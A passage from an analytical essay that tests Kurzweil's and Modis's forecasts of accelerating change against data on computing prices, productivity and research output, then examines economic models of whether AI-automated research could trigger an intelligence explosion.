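The growth rate is now c × N, so it rises exponentially. Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth. The last formula in his derivation mistakenly makes the growth rate rise linearly, but the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential. On that curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and about four months in 2100. The curve grows faster than an exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

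These equations assume that research never gets harder. The growth rate of computing power rises only while spending, N, keeps rising. If N levelled off, the growth rate would go back to being constant.

The fourth step is the least secure, because nothing guarantees that a new method will be ready when an old one runs out. Moravec thought money made the difference for computer chips. In the mid-1970s, engineers warned that chips could not shrink much further, but research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them. In other fields no replacement came. Aircraft had taken over from trains, and rockets from aircraft, but the speed record for human travel stopped rising after the moon missions.

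The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suggested that Kurzweil chose points to fit the curves he wanted. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added machines, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculator from 1901 with better value for money than a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, where anyone can check a machine's speed and price, but it does not help with historical milestones, which have no speed or price to check.

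### Computing power since 2001

Kurzweil's formula predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain. He counted the simple calculations that neural networks use, which are cheaper than ordinary ones. Even by that measure, a $1,000 graphics card in early 2024 performed only about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, one-fiftieth of his forecast. He was closer on supercomputers. He expected them to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2010, and they did so in 2012.

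The shortfall in cheap computing occurred because the growth rate stopped rising. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. This figure holds numerical precision fixed, so it excludes the large gains chipmakers made by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

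Kurzweil's own figures are more favourable. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out, a doubling every 16 months. His 2001 formula had predicted a 220,000-fold increase over the same period. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, as he had said it would, but it did not follow the double exponential in his formula.

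### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known claim in the 2001 essay is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total for the century is

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

He seems to have reached the larger figure by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the third 80, and all ten decades total 20,460 years. The same method explains his statement that a century of progress would take only 25 years. The first two decades contribute 60 years of progress, and the remaining 40 take five more years at eight times the original speed. If the rate rose smoothly, a century of progress would take 30 years.

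Both totals are enormous, but both follow from assuming ordinary exponential growth. Adams had used the same ten-year doubling time for coal power a century earlier. Any quantity that doubles every ten years grows about a thousand times as much in each century as in the one before, so Adams could have made Kurzweil's claim about the twentieth century.

Kurzweil did not say how to measure a year of progress, so his figure of 20,000 years can't be tested. In *Reinventing humanity*, he put the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If so, the first quarter of the twenty-first century, with its 100 years of progress, should have brought five times as much change as the twentieth. Life expectancy in the United States, one possible measure, rose from 47 to 77 years during the twentieth century but had reached only 79 by 2024. Mobile phones and language models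 changed much more, so the result depends on the measure.

### Where 2045 comes from

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity in his 2005 book. He estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that $1,000 would buy this much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would add a billion times the computing power of all human brains each year. Kurzweil thought this would be enough to transform human life profoundly.

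The date depends on an arbitrary threshold. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power produced each year would match the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts asks why that would not be disruptive enough. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a threshold of a million times human capacity instead of a billion would make the date ten years earlier.

The slower growth since 2005 moves the date later. Starting from the graphics card of 2024 and doubling every 16 months, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations a second until about 2075. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil nevertheless kept both of his main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. The hardware target was never a good measure of what AI can do, so missing it doesn't mean that AI will arrive late.

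Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not produce human-level AI. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) expected scientists to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years and then use them in computers. Neuroscientists are still far from doing this. Developers instead built capable AI systems by training neural networks on huge collections of text and other data. His date for human-level AI has therefore held up much better than his account of how people would build it.

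### How a milestone chart can create acceleration

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) also contains a chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, with the intervals between events shrinking steadily toward the present.

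A list can produce this pattern even if nothing has accelerated. Suppose inventors made one invention every ten years from 1160 to 2000, all equally important. A historian writing in 2000 lists the inventions of 1990 and 1980, but only one from each earlier period, with each period twice as long as the one after it. A historian with the same habits writing in 1800 would produce a list that seems to accelerate toward 1800.

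| | Dates | Gaps in years |
|---|---|---|
| All inventions | 1160, 1170, 1180 … 2000 | 10 throughout |
| List written in 1800 | 1160, 1480, 1640, 1720, 1760, 1780, 1790 | 320, 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 |
| List written in 2000 | 1360, 1680, 1840, 1920, 1960, 1980, 1990 | 320, 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 |

Both historians would see invention speeding up toward their own time. On Kurzweil's axes, each list forms a straight line, because the gap after each event is half that event's age. Comparing the two lists shows that this acceleration is an illusion. The historian of 1800 names six inventions between 1480 and 1790, while the historian of 2000 names only one. If acceleration were real and both had kept equally full records, they would agree about that period.

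The writer Kevin Kelly made a related criticism in 2006, that a chart of this kind always places the singularity close to the time it is drawn. Kurzweil replied that nobody should extend a line on two logarithmic axes into the future, and that the chart was meant only to show that acceleration had occurred. Few people doubt that invention is faster now than in the Stone Age. But the same line could appear if people remember more recent events than distant ones, so the chart can't show how much faster invention has become, or whether it was still speeding up in 2005.

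Kurzweil combined fifteen lists to answer the charge that he had chosen the events himself. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* adds a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently. A hyperbolic curve fits Panov's list almost perfectly and puts the singularity around 2027, close to the date from von Foerster's population equation. Using separate compilers doesn't protect against a bias they share, and all of them lived at about the same time and knew more about recent inventions than ancient ones.

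### Modis and the logistic curve

Much of Kurzweil's chart came from turning points that the physicist Theodore Modis had interpreted as following a logistic curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) expected change to start slowing soon.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledged the data's weaknesses. Only twelve of his fifteen lists were independent. He had dated one of the others himself and made up another from his own guesses, and one source was a biology professor's class assignment. He grouped the 302 events into 28 milestones, the last combining the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

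Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so that

change = constant / time until the next milestone.

The formula makes a short gap count as a large change by definition. If the internet followed nuclear energy and the transistor sooner than those had followed the aeroplane, change may have sped up or the later milestones may have been smaller, but the formula rules out the second explanation.

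Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic pattern to the results. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change soon after 2022. The logistic pattern predicted the next ones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In a later update, again titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he pointed out that none of the milestones the exponential had predicted by 2018 had appeared.

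Modis then identified AI as a new milestone himself. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ranked it with the internet in importance. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he dates the AI milestone to 2023 and expects the next one around 2050. He had earlier forecast that the first milestone after the internet would come 14 years later under the exponential pattern and 38 years later under the logistic. By his own dating it took 28 years, so neither forecast did well. He also moved the peak in added complexity. In 2012 he placed it in the mid-1990s, but in the 2026 paper he expects AI to add more complexity than the internet did.

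Modis's ceilings for particular technologies often turned out too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. A leading processor had about three billion in 2012, which puts his limit near 25 billion, but by 2024 Nvidia was making single chips with 104 billion. He also thought internet use in the United States had stopped growing at 72% of the population, but it later passed 90%. Early in a logistic curve, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling, so fitting such a curve is a poor way to find a limit.

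Kurzweil replied to Modis in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He said that he had made the same point about logistic curves in his own book, and that his law covered series of technologies, not just one. He argued that physics left room for computing to improve trillions of times more, and that software had improved too. One planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a further factor of roughly 43,000.

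He also said that his law concerned the capacity and price of information technologies, not economic output, car accidents, AIDS cases or population. This made the law easier to defend but much narrower than in 2001, when he had written that it applied to "all of technology" and had offered the growth of the American economy as evidence for it.

Modis raised the most serious doubt about his own work in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. He suggested that there may have been no acceleration at all, and that change may only seem to speed up because people forget important events over time. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged among his milestones, and he wondered whether anyone would know what it was in a thousand years. If forgetting explains the rising part of the curve, it undermines his logistic forecast as much as Kurzweil's exponential one.

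### Fewer innovations per head

Measures with fixed rules avoid some of the problems of milestone lists, though they can still mislead. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by world population. He reported that the rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen by 2005 to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. US patents per person also peaked, around 1915. Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, much as Price had expected science to.

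The total number of innovations had not fallen. The world had roughly 0.55 billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same rate per head means about four innovations a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Someone living in 2005 would have seen new inventions arrive more than ten times as often. The rate per head better shows whether each person's efforts produce as much as they used to. Huebner's list has a flaw even for that purpose, because the editors of a general history may not yet know which recent inventions matter.

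### American productivity after 1970

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, used economic statistics instead of lists. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he subtracted the contributions of longer hours, more machines and better education from US growth to estimate how much came from innovation. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity.

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, % a year |
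|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46 |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

Growth has sped up and slowed down, which fits neither a steadily rising rate nor a steady exponential. Gordon attributed the fast growth in the middle of the century to inventions that changed nearly every part of life, including electricity, the car, indoor plumbing and modern medicine. Many of these changes could happen only once, such as a city replacing its horses with motor vehicles. Computers produced a smaller revival from 1994 to 2004, mostly in offices and shops, and then growth slowed again.

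The slowdown happened while computing was improving very fast. Since 1970 the cost of a calculation has fallen by a factor of more than a billion, but American output per hour has risen only about two and a half times. Most of what people buy, such as housing, meals and medical care, depends on much more than computation. Even when computation is nearly free, the other costs limit how much the economy can produce.

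US output per hour has grown faster recently, rising by roughly 2% a year from 2019 to late 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the third quarter of 2025 it grew at an annual rate of nearly 5%, according to figures published in January 2026, but it rose only about 2% over the full year to that quarter. Kurzweil cited a similar quarter in 2000, when productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.3%, as evidence that the economy was entering an explosive phase.

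### Ideas getting harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their co-authors measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s to the early 2000s, or more than 5% a year. It also fell in farming and medicine.

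Of their cases, Moore's law matters most for Kurzweil's argument. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. In Kurzweil's equations, higher spending makes the growth rate rise. In the semiconductor industry, a huge increase in research effort only kept the rate from falling, so the doublings were not automatic.

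This measure is valid only if percentage growth is the right way to count research output. If each researcher added a fixed amount to productivity, percentage growth per researcher would fall even though research was as effective as ever. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that US productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If he is right, ideas need not be getting harder to find in absolute terms, but the case against Kurzweil's law is stronger, because constant additions produce linear rather than exponential growth.

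### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a decline in the kind of research people do. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the works it was built on, as though it had made them unnecessary. The index is

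(papers citing only this one − papers citing both) / all papers citing either.

Suppose six later papers cite only a new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. It can range from −1 to 1.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. For patents, it fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same, but their share shrank as the total grew.

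Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the result in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Older papers are more likely to have missing references, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remained after they adjusted for the problem.

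Reference lists have also grown longer, so later authors are more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. This lowers the index even if research has not changed. Bloom and his co-authors offer stronger evidence because they compare research effort with results such as crop yields and chip density, a method that doesn't depend on citation habits.

### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil thought the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year and that its underlying growth rate would double about every decade. Starting from 3.5%, that would give 7% by 2011, 14% by 2021 and about 20% by 2026. He considered projections of 3.5% growth for the next fifty years too low and called them incredibly naive.

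| Forecast in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Growth rate doubles about every decade | US growth averaged about 2.1% a year from 2001 to 2024 |
| Share prices should triple as people accept the law, gradually over several years | The S&P 500 index fell by about 40% by late 2002 and took until 2021 to triple |
| Recessions will probably be shallow and short | The recession of 2007–09 was the longest since the Great Depression |
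| Surviving internet companies will recover strongly | Amazon and several others became some of the world's largest companies |

*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that growth exceeded 3.5% in only two full years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, during a housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

As FAI notes, Kurzweil acknowledged in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He argued that official statistics miss most of the benefit of free digital services. A smartphone counts as a few hundred dollars of output, although it can do far more than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student. He valued the time Americans spend on social media at the minimum wage and estimated their benefit at more than $1 trillion a year.

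The benefits that output statistics miss are real but probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that US output would have been about $3 trillion a year higher by 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its pace before 2004. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used digital technology most. Output statistics also missed free services before the internet. Americans watched hours of free television every day in 1970, and valuing that time at the minimum wage would raise output for that year too.

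People still make forecasts like Kurzweil's. FAI quotes Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and perhaps triple-digit growth within about five years. It fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter at 10% would be far outside the normal range, while a quarter at 5% would not. Five years of data are a small sample, but the test is useful because it defines in advance what would count as evidence of a change.

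### An unprecedented pace in every generation

Writers since Adams have regularly described the pace of change in their own time as unprecedented. Adams thought in 1900 that the pace would be dangerously hard to keep up over the next thirty years. Toffler called the change he saw a break with all of the past, and Kurzweil expected that paradigm shifts, which had once taken centuries, would take only a few years. Modis expected a slowdown, but he still believed that people born in the 1940s were living through the fastest change in the history of the universe.

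Successive generations could all have been right to call the amount of change in their own time unprecedented. In steady exponential growth, each generation sees larger additions than any before it, even though the growth rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises too, so each generation also sees a higher rate than any before it.

People would also make these statements if they merely remembered their own time best. They kept making them after 1970, when American productivity was growing more slowly than it had for fifty years. Since people say much the same whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, their statements are very weak evidence of either. For the same reason, the long history of such claims cannot refute the next one. By Gordon's measure, anyone who said in the 1950s that American productivity was growing unusually fast was correct, and in his figures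 it has not grown faster since.

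## Does past acceleration support an intelligence explosion?

Ray Kurzweil treated the intelligence explosion as the next stage of a long acceleration. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this view conflates separate theories. He divided writers on the singularity into three schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

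| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what such minds would do | Vinge |
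| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than people can create still smarter ones | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims are compatible, but the strong ones can't all be true. If smooth curves can predict when every future invention will arrive, then the future is predictable, and an intelligence explosion would break those curves. Vinge's strong claim is also hard to reconcile with Good's, because if we can't predict what superhuman minds would do, we can't be sure they would choose to build better ones.

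Smooth curves are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. Progress in computing stayed fairly steady even as researchers' tools improved enormously, so this history gives little reason to expect a sharp acceleration when the researchers improve too. It would be better to identify what made growth speed up in the past and then consider whether AI would bring that cause back.

### An argument in six premises

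Davidson made this kind of argument for the whole economy in a 2021 report on explosive growth, and later writers have applied it to AI software alone.

1. For most of history, the growth rate of the world economy rose.
2. It rose because extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas.
3. That loop broke in the twentieth century, when richer people stopped having more children.
4. AI systems that do research would restore the loop, because money could again produce more researchers.
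5. The returns to research are high enough for the restored loop to speed up.
6. No other input, such as computing power, holds progress back.

The first premise is secure, and the fall in birth rates is good evidence for the third. The second is less certain. Kremer's comparison of regions supports it, but if Garfinkel is right that growth may have come in a single jump, the world figures provide little evidence of a loop. That would leave only Hanson's weaker argument, that growth has jumped before and might jump again.

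Even if the first three premises are true, the old loop was easier to accelerate than the new one would be. In Kremer's model, with α at two-thirds, each doubling of technology supported eight times as many people. The number of possible inventors therefore doubled three times, so growth would speed up as long as the returns to research, r, exceeded one-third. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run only twice as many artificial researchers, so r has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up. An r of one-half would have been enough for thousands of years of acceleration in a farming economy, but with the same r, AI software progress would slow down.

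The last three premises therefore need separate evidence. History can suggest that this kind of loop is possible, but we cannot infer the value of r for software from farming populations.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, expressed the fourth premise mathematically in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He started from the trend at the time, in which the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every four years. He credited this trend to at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers, and asked what would happen if machines joined them.

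Let c be the size of the community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the starting price to match the human community. Then

dc/dt = R × x

(dx/dt)/x = A × c.

The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which gives a doubling every four years if c stays at 1. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years. Together the equations give

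dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term, like the N² in von Foerster's population equation, makes c reach infinity at a finite date for any positive R. This takes less than five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and a little over 21 if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays that date by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion, but forty years of halving prices would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, so the infinity would come about 11 years later, around 2036. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and remarked that such results in science usually mean the equations have broken down. But he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold, and compared the effect to a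 century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, arriving in a single year. He called this "future shock", so Toffler's term had entered the literature on self-improving machines by 1985, though it describes a consequence of the model and is not part of the equations.

The second equation assumes that research never gets harder, since a community of fixed size keeps improving computers by the same percentage forever. Bloom and his co-authors showed that chip research does get harder. Between the early 1970s and 2014, chip density doubled more than twenty times, while the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace doubled only about four times. That puts r at around 5. With returns that high, Solomonoff's model still reaches infinity, but later. The equations also leave out the time it takes to build each new generation of chips in a factory, which is a more serious omission.

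### More minds, faster minds and better minds

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated two processes that accounts of the singularity often combine. In a "speed explosion", machines of human ability design computer processors that make the machines faster. Suppose that each design takes two years of the machines' own thinking time and doubles their speed. The first design takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many designs fit into four years. None of the machines has to be cleverer than a person. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a cleverer one, and this could happen even if none of them thought any faster.

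Chalmers also noted that Solomonoff had described a third process, rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. Of the three, only this one has a close parallel in the history of population. More food produced more people, but as far as anyone knows it did not produce people who thought faster or had better brains. So if Kremer was right about the past, his theory supports at most an acceleration from making more copies of a capable machine. Good's argument depends on better minds, for which there is no comparable historical series.

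Chalmers identified a "proportionality thesis" as the crucial assumption in the argument that minds will design better minds. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if each gain is only half the size of the last, because ability then levels off, as it could in Good's argument. Chalmers conceded that the thesis might not hold for all possible minds, but replied that it needs to hold only for one kind of system over a limited range, such as a hundred generations. If ability grew by 10% in each generation, it would be nearly 14,000 times greater after a hundred generations.

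His argument also doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. It requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with it. This makes the argument harder to dismiss but weakens its conclusion, because programming ability could explode while the ability to cure diseases improved slowly, if the two were only loosely connected.

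### The threshold at r = 1

Whether artificial researchers would speed up progress in AI software depends on whether their numbers grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Eth and Davidson (2025) described this balance with a single number, r, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that AI had taken over all of the research and that the stock of computer hardware stayed fixed.

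Let S be the efficiency of AI software and E the total research effort so far. If efficiency doubles r times whenever total effort doubles, then in suitable units

S = E^r.

On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers. Effort therefore accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt = S = E^r.

The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of E, which gives

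(dS/dt)/S = r × E^(r−1).

As E rises, the right-hand side rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Each doubling of S requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 2, the work grows by 41% and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the work quadruples and each doubling takes twice as long.

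| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. If r is 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 3.4 months, so it must fail before then.

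The table assumes that researchers working in parallel don't slow one another down, so doubling their number doubles the pace of research. If it raises the pace by only 41%, each successive doubling takes 84% as long as the last when r is 2, instead of 71%, and 1.41 times as long when r is 0.5, instead of twice as long. The threshold is still r = 1, but growth is closer to exponential in both cases.

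Progress can still be fast at first when r is below the threshold. With r at 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculated a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year, which they thought roughly matched the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time. People would have to cope with that pace when AI systems could already do a researcher's job.

### What r seems to be

Before AI takes over the work, researchers can estimate r by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth of human effort. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

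| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant case because, like today's leading systems, it depends on training neural networks. Its estimate had a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even in this case r could be above or below the threshold. Epoch measured effort by the number of authors in the field. It also measured the cost of training a system rather than the cost of running one, and only a lower running cost directly allows more copies.

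Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was about 1 to 4. They reached it partly by allowing up to a doubling of r for improvements made after the main training, and up to another doubling for systems that become more capable and not just cheaper. Neither allowance is unreasonable, but both are rough judgements. Without them, the estimates in the table cluster much closer to 1.

A bigger problem is that the supply of computing power grew rapidly throughout the years these estimates cover. If more computers caused part of the gain, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore counted both staff and the computers used for experiments as research effort. They assumed that both were tripling every year. They also used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing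 power needed to train a system to a given level, was tripling every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an r of 1, exactly at the threshold.

They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress. Progress of 2.5-fold a year would give an r of 0.8, and tenfold progress would give 2.1. Present data therefore can't show whether the fifth premise is true.

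### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that believers in an intelligence explosion assume a growth rate that almost nothing sustains for long, so they need unusually strong evidence, which he thought they had not provided. He pointed out that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many inputs tends to be held back by the scarcest one, and that physical resources run out.

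Diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion if r is above the threshold of 1, which partly answers the first of these points. To rule out an explosion, a critic has to show that difficulty rises faster than the number of artificial researchers. But Thorstad can fairly reply that the burden of proof is on those who argue for an explosion, and an estimated range for r that includes 1 does not meet it.

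He also argued that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computation has raised ratings roughly linearly. This objection depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Ord pointed out that a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and Chalmers had conceded that his own argument would fail on some rescaled measures of intelligence. The feedback loop depends on how much faster a better system does AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

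### Can thinking make up for experiments?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If more efficient software allows a thousand times as many automated researchers to run, but the computing power for experiments stays the same, the speedup in progress depends on how far careful thought can replace testing.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits how far output can rise. For example, if thinking and computing have equal weight, and the amount of thinking rises a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed, effective research effort rises about 330-fold when σ is 2.58, 32-fold when it is 1, and only twofold when it is 0.5.

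Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1, the condition already derived. If σ is below 1, it also requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. That is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the explosion without AI.

They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies had shifted their spending toward it. When they treated all computing power as alike, they got a σ of 2.58. But the leading models had also grown, so experiments close to their size had become more expensive relative to salaries, and the companies kept paying for them. When they counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they got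 a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of the two results is correct. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, with salaries partly estimated from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one-third of the computing used for training in every case. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warned that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

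Eth and Davidson gave several reasons to think that artificial researchers could work around a shortage of computers. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Artificial researchers could also check experiments for errors before running them and stop unpromising ones early. These are good reasons to expect that research effort can partly substitute for computing power. But Eth and Davidson acknowledged that if the leading systems keep growing, useful experiments may have to grow with them. More efficient software would then allow larger experiments, but not more of them.

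Fixed hardware may also limit what better algorithms can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, new algorithms would bring no benefit until someone built more computers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less pessimistic reading, in which researchers found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because they expected to have them, and might otherwise have found different ones.

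The amount of hardware can also grow, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on chips. This loop resembles the historical one with population more closely than the software loop does, since higher output again increases the inputs to research. It is also slower than the software loop, because chips and power stations take time to build. The revenue of leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still provide most of the money these companies spend.

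### Weak links

In his 2026 paper on AI and the economic future, Charles Jones compared production to a chain whose strength depends on its weakest links. If a project has ten steps of equal length and a machine makes nine of them instantaneous, the project finishes ten times as fast. Further improvements to those nine steps don't make it any faster.

AI research has links of this kind too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models it as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Cheaper AI adds more labour to the tasks that machines already do. More capable AI also shrinks the share that machines cannot do. If people are still needed for 5% of the work, all the human researchers can concentrate on that share, giving it twenty times as much attention as before. Progress can then speed up about twentyfold, but no further unless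 the share keeps falling. If it falls to 1%, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

Weak links are therefore a better argument against endless acceleration than against a large acceleration. They also imply that a long period of modest effects is weak evidence about the end of the process, because automating the last few human tasks would matter more than automating the first half. Automating the first 50% of tasks only doubles the limit, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five.

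AI systems that do research could improve software very quickly while the need to build factories, run clinical trials and get planning permission still slowed the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from broad ones that raise economic output, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Mathematics and software are the most likely fields to speed up, since a computer can check a proof or a program without waiting for results from the physical world.

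### What physical limits rule out

No version of the argument can justify growth without bound. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach only the matter and energy within a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Sandberg concluded that any growth that needs physical resources must eventually slow to that rate or below, so it cannot stay exponential. Information storage is also limited. By the formula he gives, a one-kilogram object about one metre across can store at most about 10⁴³ bits. A one-terabyte drive stores about 10¹³ bits, so storage could double roughly a hundred more times.

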